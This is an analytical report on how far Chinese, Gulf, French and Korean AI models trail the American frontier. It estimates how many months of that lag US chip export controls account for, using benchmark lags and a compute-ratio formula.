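Outside mathematics, K2 Think was about as good as DeepSeek's original R1. OpenAI's o1 had passed R1's general level in December 2024, which would put K2 Think about nine months behind the frontier when it came out in September 2025. This estimate is rough, because Epoch AI has not scored K2 Think and these tests leave out long tasks with tools.

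In January 2026 MBZUAI replaced the Alibaba model underlying K2 Think with one of its own. MBZUAI's *K2 Think V2* (2026) calls the new 70-billion-parameter version "fully sovereign" and says the university prepared all the training data. Artificial Analysis scored the new version 4 points above the model it was built on. Its rate of made-up answers fell from 89 to 52 percent on one test, and its score on long documents rose from 33 to 53 percent.

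MBZUAI describes the model as the strongest "fully open-source" reasoning model. That category excludes DeepSeek, Kimi and Qwen because it covers only models whose developers publish their training data and code. The university also says it has not yet trained the model to use tools. The model's reinforcement learning took about 250 steps, compared with 10,400 for DeepSeek's R1-Zero, so there was probably room for improvement.

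### Saudi Arabia's ALLaM and Humain

Saudi Arabia has focused on Arabic-language models. Its data and AI authority built the first ALLaM models mainly by adding Arabic vocabulary to Meta's Llama 2 and training it further on Arabic and English text, though it also trained a small version from scratch. In 2025 the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund set up a company called Humain to build data centres and develop models. Humain took over ALLaM and released a chat service based on a 34-billion-parameter version.

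Epoch AI's table has no Saudi model, so it can't be used to calculate how far Saudi Arabia lags behind the frontier. ALLaM's size and purpose suggest that it was not meant to compete there.

### American licences for the Gulf

Washington has approved increasingly large shipments to the Gulf since 2025:

| Date | Buyer | Chips | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Microsoft, for the UAE | More than 60,000 | "Stringent" safeguards |
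| November 2025 | G42 (UAE) | Up to 35,000 GB300s | Security and reporting rules |
| November 2025 | Humain (Saudi Arabia) | Up to 35,000 GB300s | Security and reporting rules |
| July 2026 | UAE government, G42, Core42 and American companies in the UAE | No public limit | G42 and Core42 must become American companies |
| November 2026 | Qatar | Up to 300,000 through 2028 (reported) | Unpublished |

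Microsoft's licences, reported in Fortune's *Microsoft to send Nvidia’s top AI chips to the UAE* (2025), cover the equivalent of about 19,000 H100s. The total looks larger because Microsoft counted the chips as equivalents of the older A100.

G42, the UAE's main AI company, belongs to a group controlled by the country's national security adviser. The U.S. Department of Commerce approved chip exports to G42 and Saudi Arabia's Humain, and its *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* said the approvals would promote "continued American AI dominance". Each approval covered 35,000 GB300s. A GB300 is at least as powerful as a B200, so each company's chips would equal about 80,000 H100s or more, which exceeds the diffusion rule's basic cap of roughly 50,000 for a whole middle-tier country. A single cluster of 35,000 GB300s could match GPT-5's estimated training compute in about four weeks.

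The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) went further in its July 2026 rule, moving the UAE to a more favourable country group. *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026) lists Amazon, Apple and xAI among the American companies that no longer need licences for chips in the UAE.

The exemption for G42 and its subsidiary Core42 lapses if they "fail to become U.S. companies on or before April 10, 2027", according to the rule quoted in Skadden's *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE* (2026). This condition supports critics who say that countries can have advanced AI only on American terms. It also complicates comparisons between countries, since a future G42 model could be an American company's model trained in Abu Dhabi.

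Washington also attached conditions about China. The UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and to invest in American data centres, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). G42 had already begun removing Huawei equipment and selling its shares in Chinese companies in 2024. Mattone reports in *Trump sblocca i chip per gli Emirati, nonostante il rischio cinese* (2026) that critics still fear G42 could rent computing power to Chinese companies. The remote-access rule of November 2026 addresses part of that risk. MBZUAI does not say whether the agreement was connected to its move away from Alibaba's model.

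Qatar's deal is the least certain. iFynx's *Qatar’s 300,000 AI Chips* (2026) cites press reports that a third of the chips would go to Qai, the national AI company, and the rest to data centres run by American companies. These figures are maximums, and no sale has been confirmed.

#### The Abu Dhabi campus

Most of the UAE's chips are meant for a data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi. The US and UAE presidents unveiled the 5-gigawatt campus in May 2025 (U.S. Department of Commerce, *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1*, 2025). G42 is building the first gigawatt, called Stargate UAE, with OpenAI, Oracle and other partners for about $30 billion. Mattone puts the capacity of the whole campus at 2.5 million chips.

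The first 200 megawatts were due in 2026. Nagraj (2026) reported in *UAE–US AI Campus* on 8 December that the first two buildings, which will provide that capacity, were complete. At Mattone's ratio of chips to power, 200 megawatts could power about 100,000 chips.

Licensing was not the only cause of delay. In March 2026 Iranian attacks damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE, and a month later Iran's armed forces named Stargate UAE as a possible target. Officials are now considering spreading the project's later phases across the country and putting some buildings underground. G42 says work is going ahead as planned.

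None of the Gulf models described above could have used the campus, so they do not show what Gulf developers could do with this many chips. Many of the chips will serve other companies. PC Gamer's *The US has approved billions worth of Nvidia GPU exports* describes an early plan for 500,000 chips a year, with a fifth going to G42 and much of the rest to American companies. The first permits under that plan included none for G42.

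Gulf governments can also buy a stake in a frontier AI developer. *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment* (Lee, 2026) reports that regional funds were discussing a share in an OpenAI funding round of $20 billion to $30 billion. For a country with money but few AI researchers, that may be a better investment than training its own model, though it leaves the country dependent on a foreign developer.

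### France's Mistral

Mistral, a Paris company founded in 2023, is the clearest test. France was one of the eighteen allies that the diffusion rule would have left essentially unrestricted, so neither that rule nor the earlier ones limited Mistral's chip purchases. The table shows the lag for three Mistral models, calculated from Epoch AI's September 2026 scores.

| Mistral model | Released | ECI score | First American model to reach its score | Lag in months | Best Chinese score at the time |
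|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 2 | 24 July 2024 | 127.5 | GPT-4 Turbo (9 April 2024) | 3.5 | 125.3 |
| Mistral Medium 3 | 7 May 2025 | 135.3 | o1-preview and o1-mini (12 September 2024) | 7.8 | 139.7 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 28 April 2026 | 142.5 | o1 (17 December 2024) | 16.3 | 151.0 |

In July 2024 Mistral was ahead of every Chinese developer in the table, but less than two years later it was 8.5 points behind the best of them. Its access to chips stayed unrestricted throughout, yet its lag roughly doubled from each of these models to the next, the pattern expected under the "growing lag" reading for a country under chip controls.

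The middle figure used to be very uncertain. Epoch AI's earlier score for Mistral Medium 3 had a confidence interval from 124.9 to 136.5, and a score at the low end would have meant a lag of more than two years. The September interval is narrower, and every score in it gives a lag of about eight months if the American scores are held fixed. The same method gives a lag of 12 to 16 months for Medium 3.5. Even 12 months is more than twice the five-month lag of Kimi K2.6, which Moonshot released eight days before Medium 3.5.

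The 16-month figure may overstate Mistral's lag. Epoch AI has not scored every Mistral model, so an earlier one may have reached the same level sooner. Medium 3.5 is also a mid-sized model rather than an attempt at the strongest possible one. But Mistral's lag would match China's only if it had released a much better model.

### South Korea's national programme

South Korea was also among the eighteen allies, and its companies Samsung and SK Hynix make most of the world's high-bandwidth memory. In October 2025 Nvidia agreed to supply more than 260,000 chips to the Korean government and companies.

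By then, however, the government had concluded that Korean developers needed help. In August 2025 it chose five teams, led by Naver Cloud, SK Telecom, LG, Upstage and NC AI, to build national models with state-funded chips and data. It planned to eliminate the weakest teams in stages, and it dropped Naver Cloud and NC AI in January 2026. The teams had to develop their own models, and one objection to Naver's entry was that it used a component from Alibaba's Qwen.

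Epoch AI's table has no Korean model, so it gives no Korean lag to compare with Mistral's. But Korea's programme shows that its government thought the country's developers were far enough behind to need public support, even though Korea had ready access to chips and a large role in making them.

### Unrestricted developers that also trail

Some American companies provide another test, because they face no export controls and several have more chips than any Chinese developer. The table shows how far recent models lag in Epoch AI's September scores.

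| Model | Developer | Under chip controls | Released | ECI score | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot (China) | Yes | July 2026 | 157.3 | 4.4 |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | Meta (United States) | No | August 2026 | 155.2 | 5.9 |
| Grok 4.6 | xAI (United States) | No | August 2026 | 156.2 | 6.2 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | Nvidia (United States) | No | June 2026 | 143.1 | 14.1 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | Mistral (France) | No | April 2026 | 142.5 | 16.3 |

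Moonshot was closer to the frontier than the four unrestricted developers, Meta, xAI, Nvidia and Mistral. The differences between Moonshot, Meta and xAI are within the margin of error, but Nvidia and Mistral were clearly further behind. Nvidia makes the chips and could have used as many as it liked, but it earns its money from selling them and may publish models mainly to give customers something to run.

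Chip rules therefore cannot be the main reason France trails, and they are probably not the main reason India does. India's Sarvam 105B was at least 14 months behind on release, as measured by a different index. The Gulf is harder to judge because licences did delay its chips. But Falcon-180B was already inefficient for its size before the licence requirement, and K2 Think's small reinforcement learning runs suggest MBZUAI was not fully using the available methods.

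#### Money, skilled staff and markets

Money explains much of Mistral's position. It raised €1.7 billion in September 2025, one of Europe's largest technology investments, but Alibaba spends several times that on equipment in a single quarter. Mistral couldn't afford a frontier-sized cluster even if every government allowed the purchase.

The UAE shows that money is not enough either. Its government could have paid for a much larger model than K2 Think, but a country of about 11 million people has few experienced AI researchers and must recruit most of them from abroad. China trains far more of its own, and its leading developers can hire each other's researchers and learn from each other's published models.

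A larger home market also helps developers, because more customers bring in more revenue for chips and research and more evidence of where a model fails. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, which leaves more Chinese customers to Chinese developers. Mistral has to compete with the best American models for customers in Paris, and a Korean or Emirati company has a much smaller home market.

Developers also differ in how much they learn from stronger models. Anthropic has not publicly accused any French or Emirati developer of distilling Claude on the scale it alleges Chinese developers have. This difference in distillation could explain some of the Chinese developers' lead over Mistral, but not why Mistral trails American developers.

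The comparison is much weaker evidence of how the controls affect China. A developer short of money, staff or customers may be unable to make good use of more chips. Chinese developers have many skilled engineers and a huge home market, so chips are more likely to be what they lack. The same export rule could therefore make almost no difference to Mistral but delay Moonshot by several months.

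## What the gap would have been without the controls

The effect of the controls is the difference between the actual lag of Chinese models and what the lag would have been without the controls, so the actual lag alone doesn't show how many months the controls have added. In October 2026 Jake Sullivan, who had called for "as large of a lead as possible" in 2022, put the American lead at about six months, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Jake Sullivan, Ylli Bajraktari Warn of Narrowing Gap in AI Development* (2026). Critics can say that six months is very little after four years of restrictions, and supporters can reply that without the controls the lead might have been one month, or none. A steady lag is consistent with both arguments.

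We can only roughly estimate the gap without the controls, based on how much more compute China would have had and how many months that compute would have taken off the gap.

### From compute to months

A simple model converts a compute advantage into a lag using effective compute, which is the amount of calculation multiplied by the efficiency of the methods. A developer whose methods become three times as efficient triples its effective compute without buying more chips.

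Suppose the leader's effective compute grows by a factor of g every year, and the follower always has 1/R as much. The leader had the follower's present amount L years ago, where g to the power L equals R. Taking logarithms gives:

L = ln R ÷ ln g

With R = 5 and g = 13, the lag is 1.61 ÷ 2.56 = 0.63 years, or 7.5 months.

The value of R comes from AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins*, which estimated that the United States had about 75 percent of the world's advanced AI chips in 2024 and China about 15 percent. The value of g combines two trends. McGuire reports in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that the compute used for frontier training runs has grown 4.2-fold a year since 2018. If methods also become three times as efficient each year, g is 4.2 × 3 = 12.6, or about 13.

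In this model, a constant ratio produces a constant lag, however large the absolute difference becomes. If the leader has 500,000 chips and the follower 100,000, and both expand tenfold, the difference grows from 400,000 chips to 4 million, but the lag is still 7.5 months. The lag grows only if the ratio R grows, by 3.2 months for each doubling.

In the model, even a complete cut-off from new chips would not halt China's progress, because better methods would get more out of its old chips. But if American compute grew 4.2-fold a year during the cut-off, China's lag would grow by 6.7 months every year.

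#### Current estimates of the ratio

Estimates of R range from about 3 to 9. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* projected 14.3 million AI chips in the United States and 4.6 million in China at the end of 2025, and noted that the gap in compute would be larger because American chips are better. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) puts the national ratio at 9, but the ratio between a leading American laboratory and a Chinese counterpart at about 3.5.

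The table also includes a higher value of g. The upper estimate from the ECI's faster rise is that methods have improved thirteenfold a year since the first reasoning models. If so, g is 4.2 × 13, or about 55.

| Comparison | R | Lag in months if g = 13 | Lag in months if g = 55 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips in each country, end of 2025 (CSIS) | 3.1 | 5.3 | 3.4 |
| Leading American and Chinese laboratories (Parrack) | 3.5 | 5.9 | 3.8 |
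| National shares of chips, 2024 (AI Futures Project) | 5 | 7.5 | 4.8 |
| National shares of compute added since 2022 (Epoch AI) | 7.2 | 9.2 | 5.9 |
| National compute, October 2026 (Parrack) | 9 | 10.3 | 6.6 |

The measured lag averaged 6.3 months from January to August 2026, well inside this range. This supports the model only mildly, because the range is wide enough to include most plausible lags.

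In April 2026 Epoch AI made a "weak" guess that the overall compute ratio had not changed much, and that this was why the capability gap hadn't either. The estimates in the table could instead suggest that the ratio rose from 5 to 7.2. That would add 1.7 months to the lag, close to the 1.4-month rise in the average lag between 2025 and 2026. The match may be a coincidence, since the two ratios come from different researchers and methods. China's compute is also hard to count. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) estimated that its database covered only 10 to 20 percent of Chinese capacity.

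#### What the model leaves out

The formula assumes that both sides know the same methods at the same time. If a follower learns each new method four months late, its lag is 1.7 months longer. Less compute may also slow a follower's own research. Parrack estimates that a 3.5-fold compute advantage makes research about 1.9 times as fast.

Distillation has the opposite effect. Epoch AI guesses that it shrinks a tenfold compute disadvantage by "several times" but does not close it. If "several" means three, distillation cuts the lag by about five months.

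National totals can mislead too, because no single developer uses all of a country's chips. The AI Futures Project estimated that Google, probably the American company with the most compute, had only about 15 percent of the world's advanced AI compute, and that DeepSeek had barely 1 percent. China could shorten its lag without any new chips by concentrating its existing ones in one project.

The formula also says nothing about money, data or staff, which is why it cannot explain Mistral's lag.

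Finally, it treats the follower's progress as independent of the leader's. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, point out that a slowdown in the United States would slow China as well, because Chinese companies would have weaker models to distil and less advanced methods to steal. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing*, separate what China achieves with its own chips, staff and data from what it derives from the United States, including smuggled chips and distilled answers. Chinese developers could be six months behind overall but much further behind in what they could do alone.

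### How many months the controls account for

To estimate the effect of the controls, only the change in R matters:

months added = 12 × ln(R with controls ÷ R without) ÷ ln g

The table applies this to three guesses about the world without controls.

| Without the controls | R would be lower by a factor of | Months added by the controls if g = 13 | If g = 55 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese companies could not have afforded more compute | 1 | 0 | 0 |
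| They would have spent the same but paid less | 1.6 | 2.2 | 1.4 |
| China would have kept its earlier share of Nvidia's sales | 2.6 | 4.5 | 2.9 |

A lack of money, more than the controls, may have limited Chinese laboratories' computing power. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* attributes their compute shortage to both the controls and limited capital. Alibaba planned to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone.

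But a lack of money cannot be the whole explanation. DeepSeek's founder said in a 2024 interview, quoted by AI Frontiers, that "money has never been the problem for us". McGuire argues that Chinese cloud companies invest so little mainly because they cannot get chips. Companies that lacked only money would also have had little reason to buy smuggled chips.

The second guess relies on the AI Futures Project's tentative estimate that compute costs Chinese companies around 60 percent more than it would without sanctions. On that estimate, the same budgets would have bought 1.6 times as much compute without sanctions. The true figure is probably higher, because the companies would have spent more if they could have bought the best chips freely.

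The third uses McGuire's figure that China provided 20 to 25 percent of Nvidia's revenue before the controls. If China had 22.5 percent of the world's AI compute instead of 10 percent, and everyone else's share shrank in proportion, R would fall from 7.2 to 2.8. That may overstate the share China would have had. Nvidia's earlier revenue included chips for video games, and American spending on data centres has grown so fast that China's share would probably have fallen anyway.

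None of the three includes chips that China might have made itself. AI Frontiers argues that SMIC would have bought its first extreme ultraviolet machine in 2019 if the Netherlands had not blocked the sale, and would probably have become the second-largest maker of advanced AI chips after TSMC. If so, the restrictions on chipmaking tools may have set China back more than the restrictions on chips. But the Netherlands blocked the sale three years before the first AI chip rules, so the block was part of a longer history of American pressure.

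The most plausible range for the gap without the controls is therefore about one and a half to four and a half months. This is an illustration, not a measurement, and it leaves out any efficiency gains that chip scarcity forced Chinese developers to make. For comparison with the actual gap, a reader's reply in *Mo Abu Baker's Shortform* (2026) cites an ECI score of 162 for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, a level that GPT-5.5 Pro had first exceeded six months earlier. Raschka's index gave a much shorter lag of 64 days. Without the controls, American developers would probably still have led on average, but at the lower end of the range a single strong Chinese release could have taken first place.

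### Before and after each tightening

If the controls work, the Chinese lag should have grown after each tightening. It did not follow that pattern.

| Change | Lag afterwards | Complication |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022: first AI chip controls | No comparable earlier figure | Epoch AI's scores start in 2023 |
| October 2023: ban on the H800 | Averaged 11.3 months in 2024 | Most of this was the wait for a Chinese model to match GPT-4 |
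| December 2024: limits on high-bandwidth memory | Averaged 4.9 months in 2025 | DeepSeek trained V3 and R1 on chips it already had |
| Around late 2025: crackdown on smuggling | Averaged 6.3 months from January to August 2026 | Developers rented more chips abroad |

A new model reflects decisions about chips that its developer made months or years earlier, so a change in the lag soon after a policy change is weak evidence of the policy's effect. DeepSeek released R1 seven weeks after the restrictions of December 2024 and cut the lag to 1.1 months, but that doesn't show that the restrictions helped China. Kimi K2.5 shortened the lag from 9.4 months to 5.7 in January 2026, the same month the restrictions were loosened, but Moonshot must have trained it before any chips could have arrived under the new licensing policy.

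The delay is partly due to old chips, like the H800s that Moonshot used for Kimi K2.5, and partly due to Washington closing the loopholes one at a time. EconoTimes reports that smuggling appeared to peak between late 2024 and the middle of 2025, though smugglers may have become better at hiding it. *China's Growing US Tech Eclipse* (Parekh, 2026), a newsletter that summarises reporting by The Information, reports that remote access then became the more popular route. Moonshot got the vast majority of its Nvidia computing power from data centres outside China, and this power was vital in training Kimi K3.

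An unchanged ban becomes stricter as new generations of chips come out. In 2023, a Chinese company with H800s had processors as fast as its American competitors'. By late 2025, the best American chips were about five times as powerful as Huawei's best, and McGuire expects them to be 17 times as powerful by late 2027. If R rose in the same proportion, the lag would grow by almost six months.

That supports the view that most of the effect is still to come. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, predicted in July that the capability gap should widen as the controls increasingly hindered China. The gap has not clearly widened since. Delayed effects are a reasonable explanation, but they could explain any result unless the people who predict them also say when they should appear.

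#### Why statistical studies are scarce

No econometric study appears to have measured how the controls changed the lag between American and Chinese models. The nearest work measures other outcomes, such as innovation at firms, rather than a country's distance from the frontier. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), for example, cites a 2024 CSIS study that found no harm to innovation across thirty firms.

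The usual method would be to compare the change in China's lag with the change in a similar country without controls, but a poorly matched country can make the result badly wrong. Mistral, a French company, went from 3.5 months behind in July 2024 to 16.3 in April 2026, while the average Chinese lag fell from 11.3 months to 6.3. Using Mistral as the comparison, we would conclude that the controls shortened China's lag by about a year and a half. More likely, Mistral is a poor stand-in for an unrestricted China.

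There are also too few leading models to separate a rule's effects from those of other events, such as the arrival of reasoning models. CSIS warns that the controls have no well-defined measures of success, so analysts alternately praise and condemn them.

### The restrictions of late 2026

The closest thing to an experiment began in autumn 2026, when Chinese developers lost much of their access to American models and chips within about three months. Anthropic and OpenAI began policing distillation far more aggressively in September, and the rule on rented chips took effect on 19 November.

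| Developer | Already happened | Forecast | Who says so |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tencent | Left some prepaid computing contracts | The next Hunyuan model may take longer | Its president, on the record, for the forecast |
| Z.ai | GLM-5.5 missed its planned November release | Release in early 2027 or later | Unnamed people |
| Moonshot | Dropped a $150 million deal for chips in Indonesia | Six months between major models could become 12 or more | Unnamed people for the forecast |
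| DeepSeek | — | The American lead could grow to nine months | Unnamed researchers |

Only Z.ai's delay had affected a model by late November. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports, citing two people familiar with the matter, that the company had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with roughly 3 trillion parameters, in November. It had not released the model by 26 November. One of the two people blamed the delay partly on better safeguards against distillation and said the new chip rule could push the release into 2027. Z.ai did not immediately comment. The rule had been in force for only a week, so it cannot explain much of the delay up to that point.

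Tencent's statement is the most reliable, because its president, Martin Lau, made it publicly to investors. He said limits on both rented and self-built computing power would inevitably affect training, according to TMTPost's *腾讯：可能需要更长时间才能推出下一个版本模型* (2026). He did not say how long this would delay the next model. 卫夕指北 (2026), in *小微日活3000万*, adds that Tencent had left some prepaid computing contracts. By iFeng's account, Tencent had released a major version of Hunyuan about every two months in 2026, so even a short delay should soon be visible.

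Moonshot's forecast applies only if it loses all its overseas computing power. Kimi K2.5 came out in late January 2026 and K3 in mid-July, which fits the six-month interval. The next major model would be due around January 2027 on a six-month schedule and around July on a twelve-month one. Even if each model were as close to the frontier on release as before, doubling the interval would raise Moonshot's average lag by three months, because the lag grows by a month every month between releases. Releases by other Chinese developers would reduce the effect on China as a whole.

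The formula also suggests that the rule will hurt some developers much more than others. If China lost all its rented chips, its total would fall from perhaps 2.8 million H100 equivalents to 1.9 million, which would add less than two months to the country's lag. But a developer that lost four-fifths of its compute would fall another seven and a half months behind.

DeepSeek's estimate concerns distillation rather than chips. According to Parekh, its researchers said in internal discussions in October that the gap, then about three to six months, could widen to nine months if American companies shut off distillation completely. That increase of three to six months agrees with the five months the formula gives for losing a threefold saving. But the estimate became public through unnamed sources, and it assumes a complete cut-off, which has not happened. It also predates the chip rule, so it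 excludes any delay from losing rented chips.

This has serious flaws as an experiment. Two restrictions arrived almost together, Nvidia halted sales to China in the same week as the chip rule, and Beijing was already blocking imports. Existing data centres have until February 2027 to get licences. The leading developers have also progressed unevenly. Parrack notes that failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have delayed OpenAI by weeks to months. If American developers slow down too, the lag could stay the same even though the restrictions are working.

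### The dispute over whether the controls work

McGuire defends the controls mainly on the evidence that Huawei keeps falling further behind Nvidia. Even on assumptions that favour Huawei, he expects its output of computing power to fall from 5 percent of Nvidia's in 2025 to 2 percent in 2027. Anthropic, which competes with Chinese developers, also credits the controls with protecting a substantial American lead in compute. AI Futures Project thinks stricter enforcement could determine whether the American lead nearly disappears by 2030 or remains strong past 2035.

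The best reply is that a lead in chips has not produced a growing lead in models. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that controls alone will largely fail to slow Chinese AI, because of smuggling and because developers can improve models without the best chips. In *Whack-a-Chip* (2024), Gupta, Walker and Reddie made the same case using the example of Tencent, which had powered its Hunyuan-Large model with H20s, chips that Nvidia could then sell legally. The three researchers concluded that such efficiency gains had eroded the American advantage.

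Two years later Tencent's president said a shortage of computing power would slow its next model. Efficient methods had let the company do more with each chip, but it still needed more chips. McGuire's side can also argue that the lag would have shrunk without the controls. The estimate of one and a half to four and a half months supports that argument, but it also implies that the controls have extended the US lead by months rather than years.

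A different criticism is that the rules target the wrong quantity. AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* argues that current controls do not protect America's relative advantage in compute. In the formula, that compute ratio determines the lag. A ban on the best chips may do little to preserve the ratio if China can buy enough slightly weaker ones.

#### Building a rival chip industry

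Others think the controls backfire. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has argued that China should keep access to his company's chips, though he has an obvious commercial interest. The Brookings argument that scarcity made Chinese developers more efficient also supports this view. In a 2024 study cited in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, CSIS researchers warned that Chinese companies would respond by removing American parts from their products and designing around the restrictions.

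Recent events give this view some support. Alibaba says it will train its next model on Chinese chips, and Lau expects China's suppliers to catch up even though the embargo will slow AI for now, according to Caixin's *腾讯投入AI拉低利润 算力投入持续至2028年* (2026). The controls also make it easier for Huawei to sell chips to Chinese companies that cannot buy Nvidia's.

The ban on selling chips to China gives Huawei customers, while the ban on selling chipmaking tools limits how much it can produce for them. So far the second effect has been much larger. Huawei's output remains a small fraction of Nvidia's, and AI Frontiers' account of SMIC suggests that China would have had a far stronger chip industry if it had been free to buy the tools. Allowing more Nvidia sales might not take away Huawei's customers either, since Beijing is holding back imports that Washington has approved. The argument that the controls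 backfire is stronger for the 2030s, when Chinese factories may no longer need foreign tools.

#### Mixed results

In its earlier assessment, from July 2025, AI Frontiers found that the controls had badly damaged Chinese chipmaking and kept Chinese companies from building AI data centres abroad, but had not seriously slowed improvements in Chinese models. It was unsure whether they had slowed the use of AI within China, because media reports suggested that up to 80 percent of the country's AI chips might be idle.

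This position fits the published record best, but its conclusion about models has a weakness. AI Frontiers considered what SMIC would have achieved in chipmaking without the controls, but for models it mainly compared Chinese benchmark scores with American ones. A small gap shows that Chinese developers stayed competitive, but they could still have lost several months to the controls, or even a chance to take the lead.
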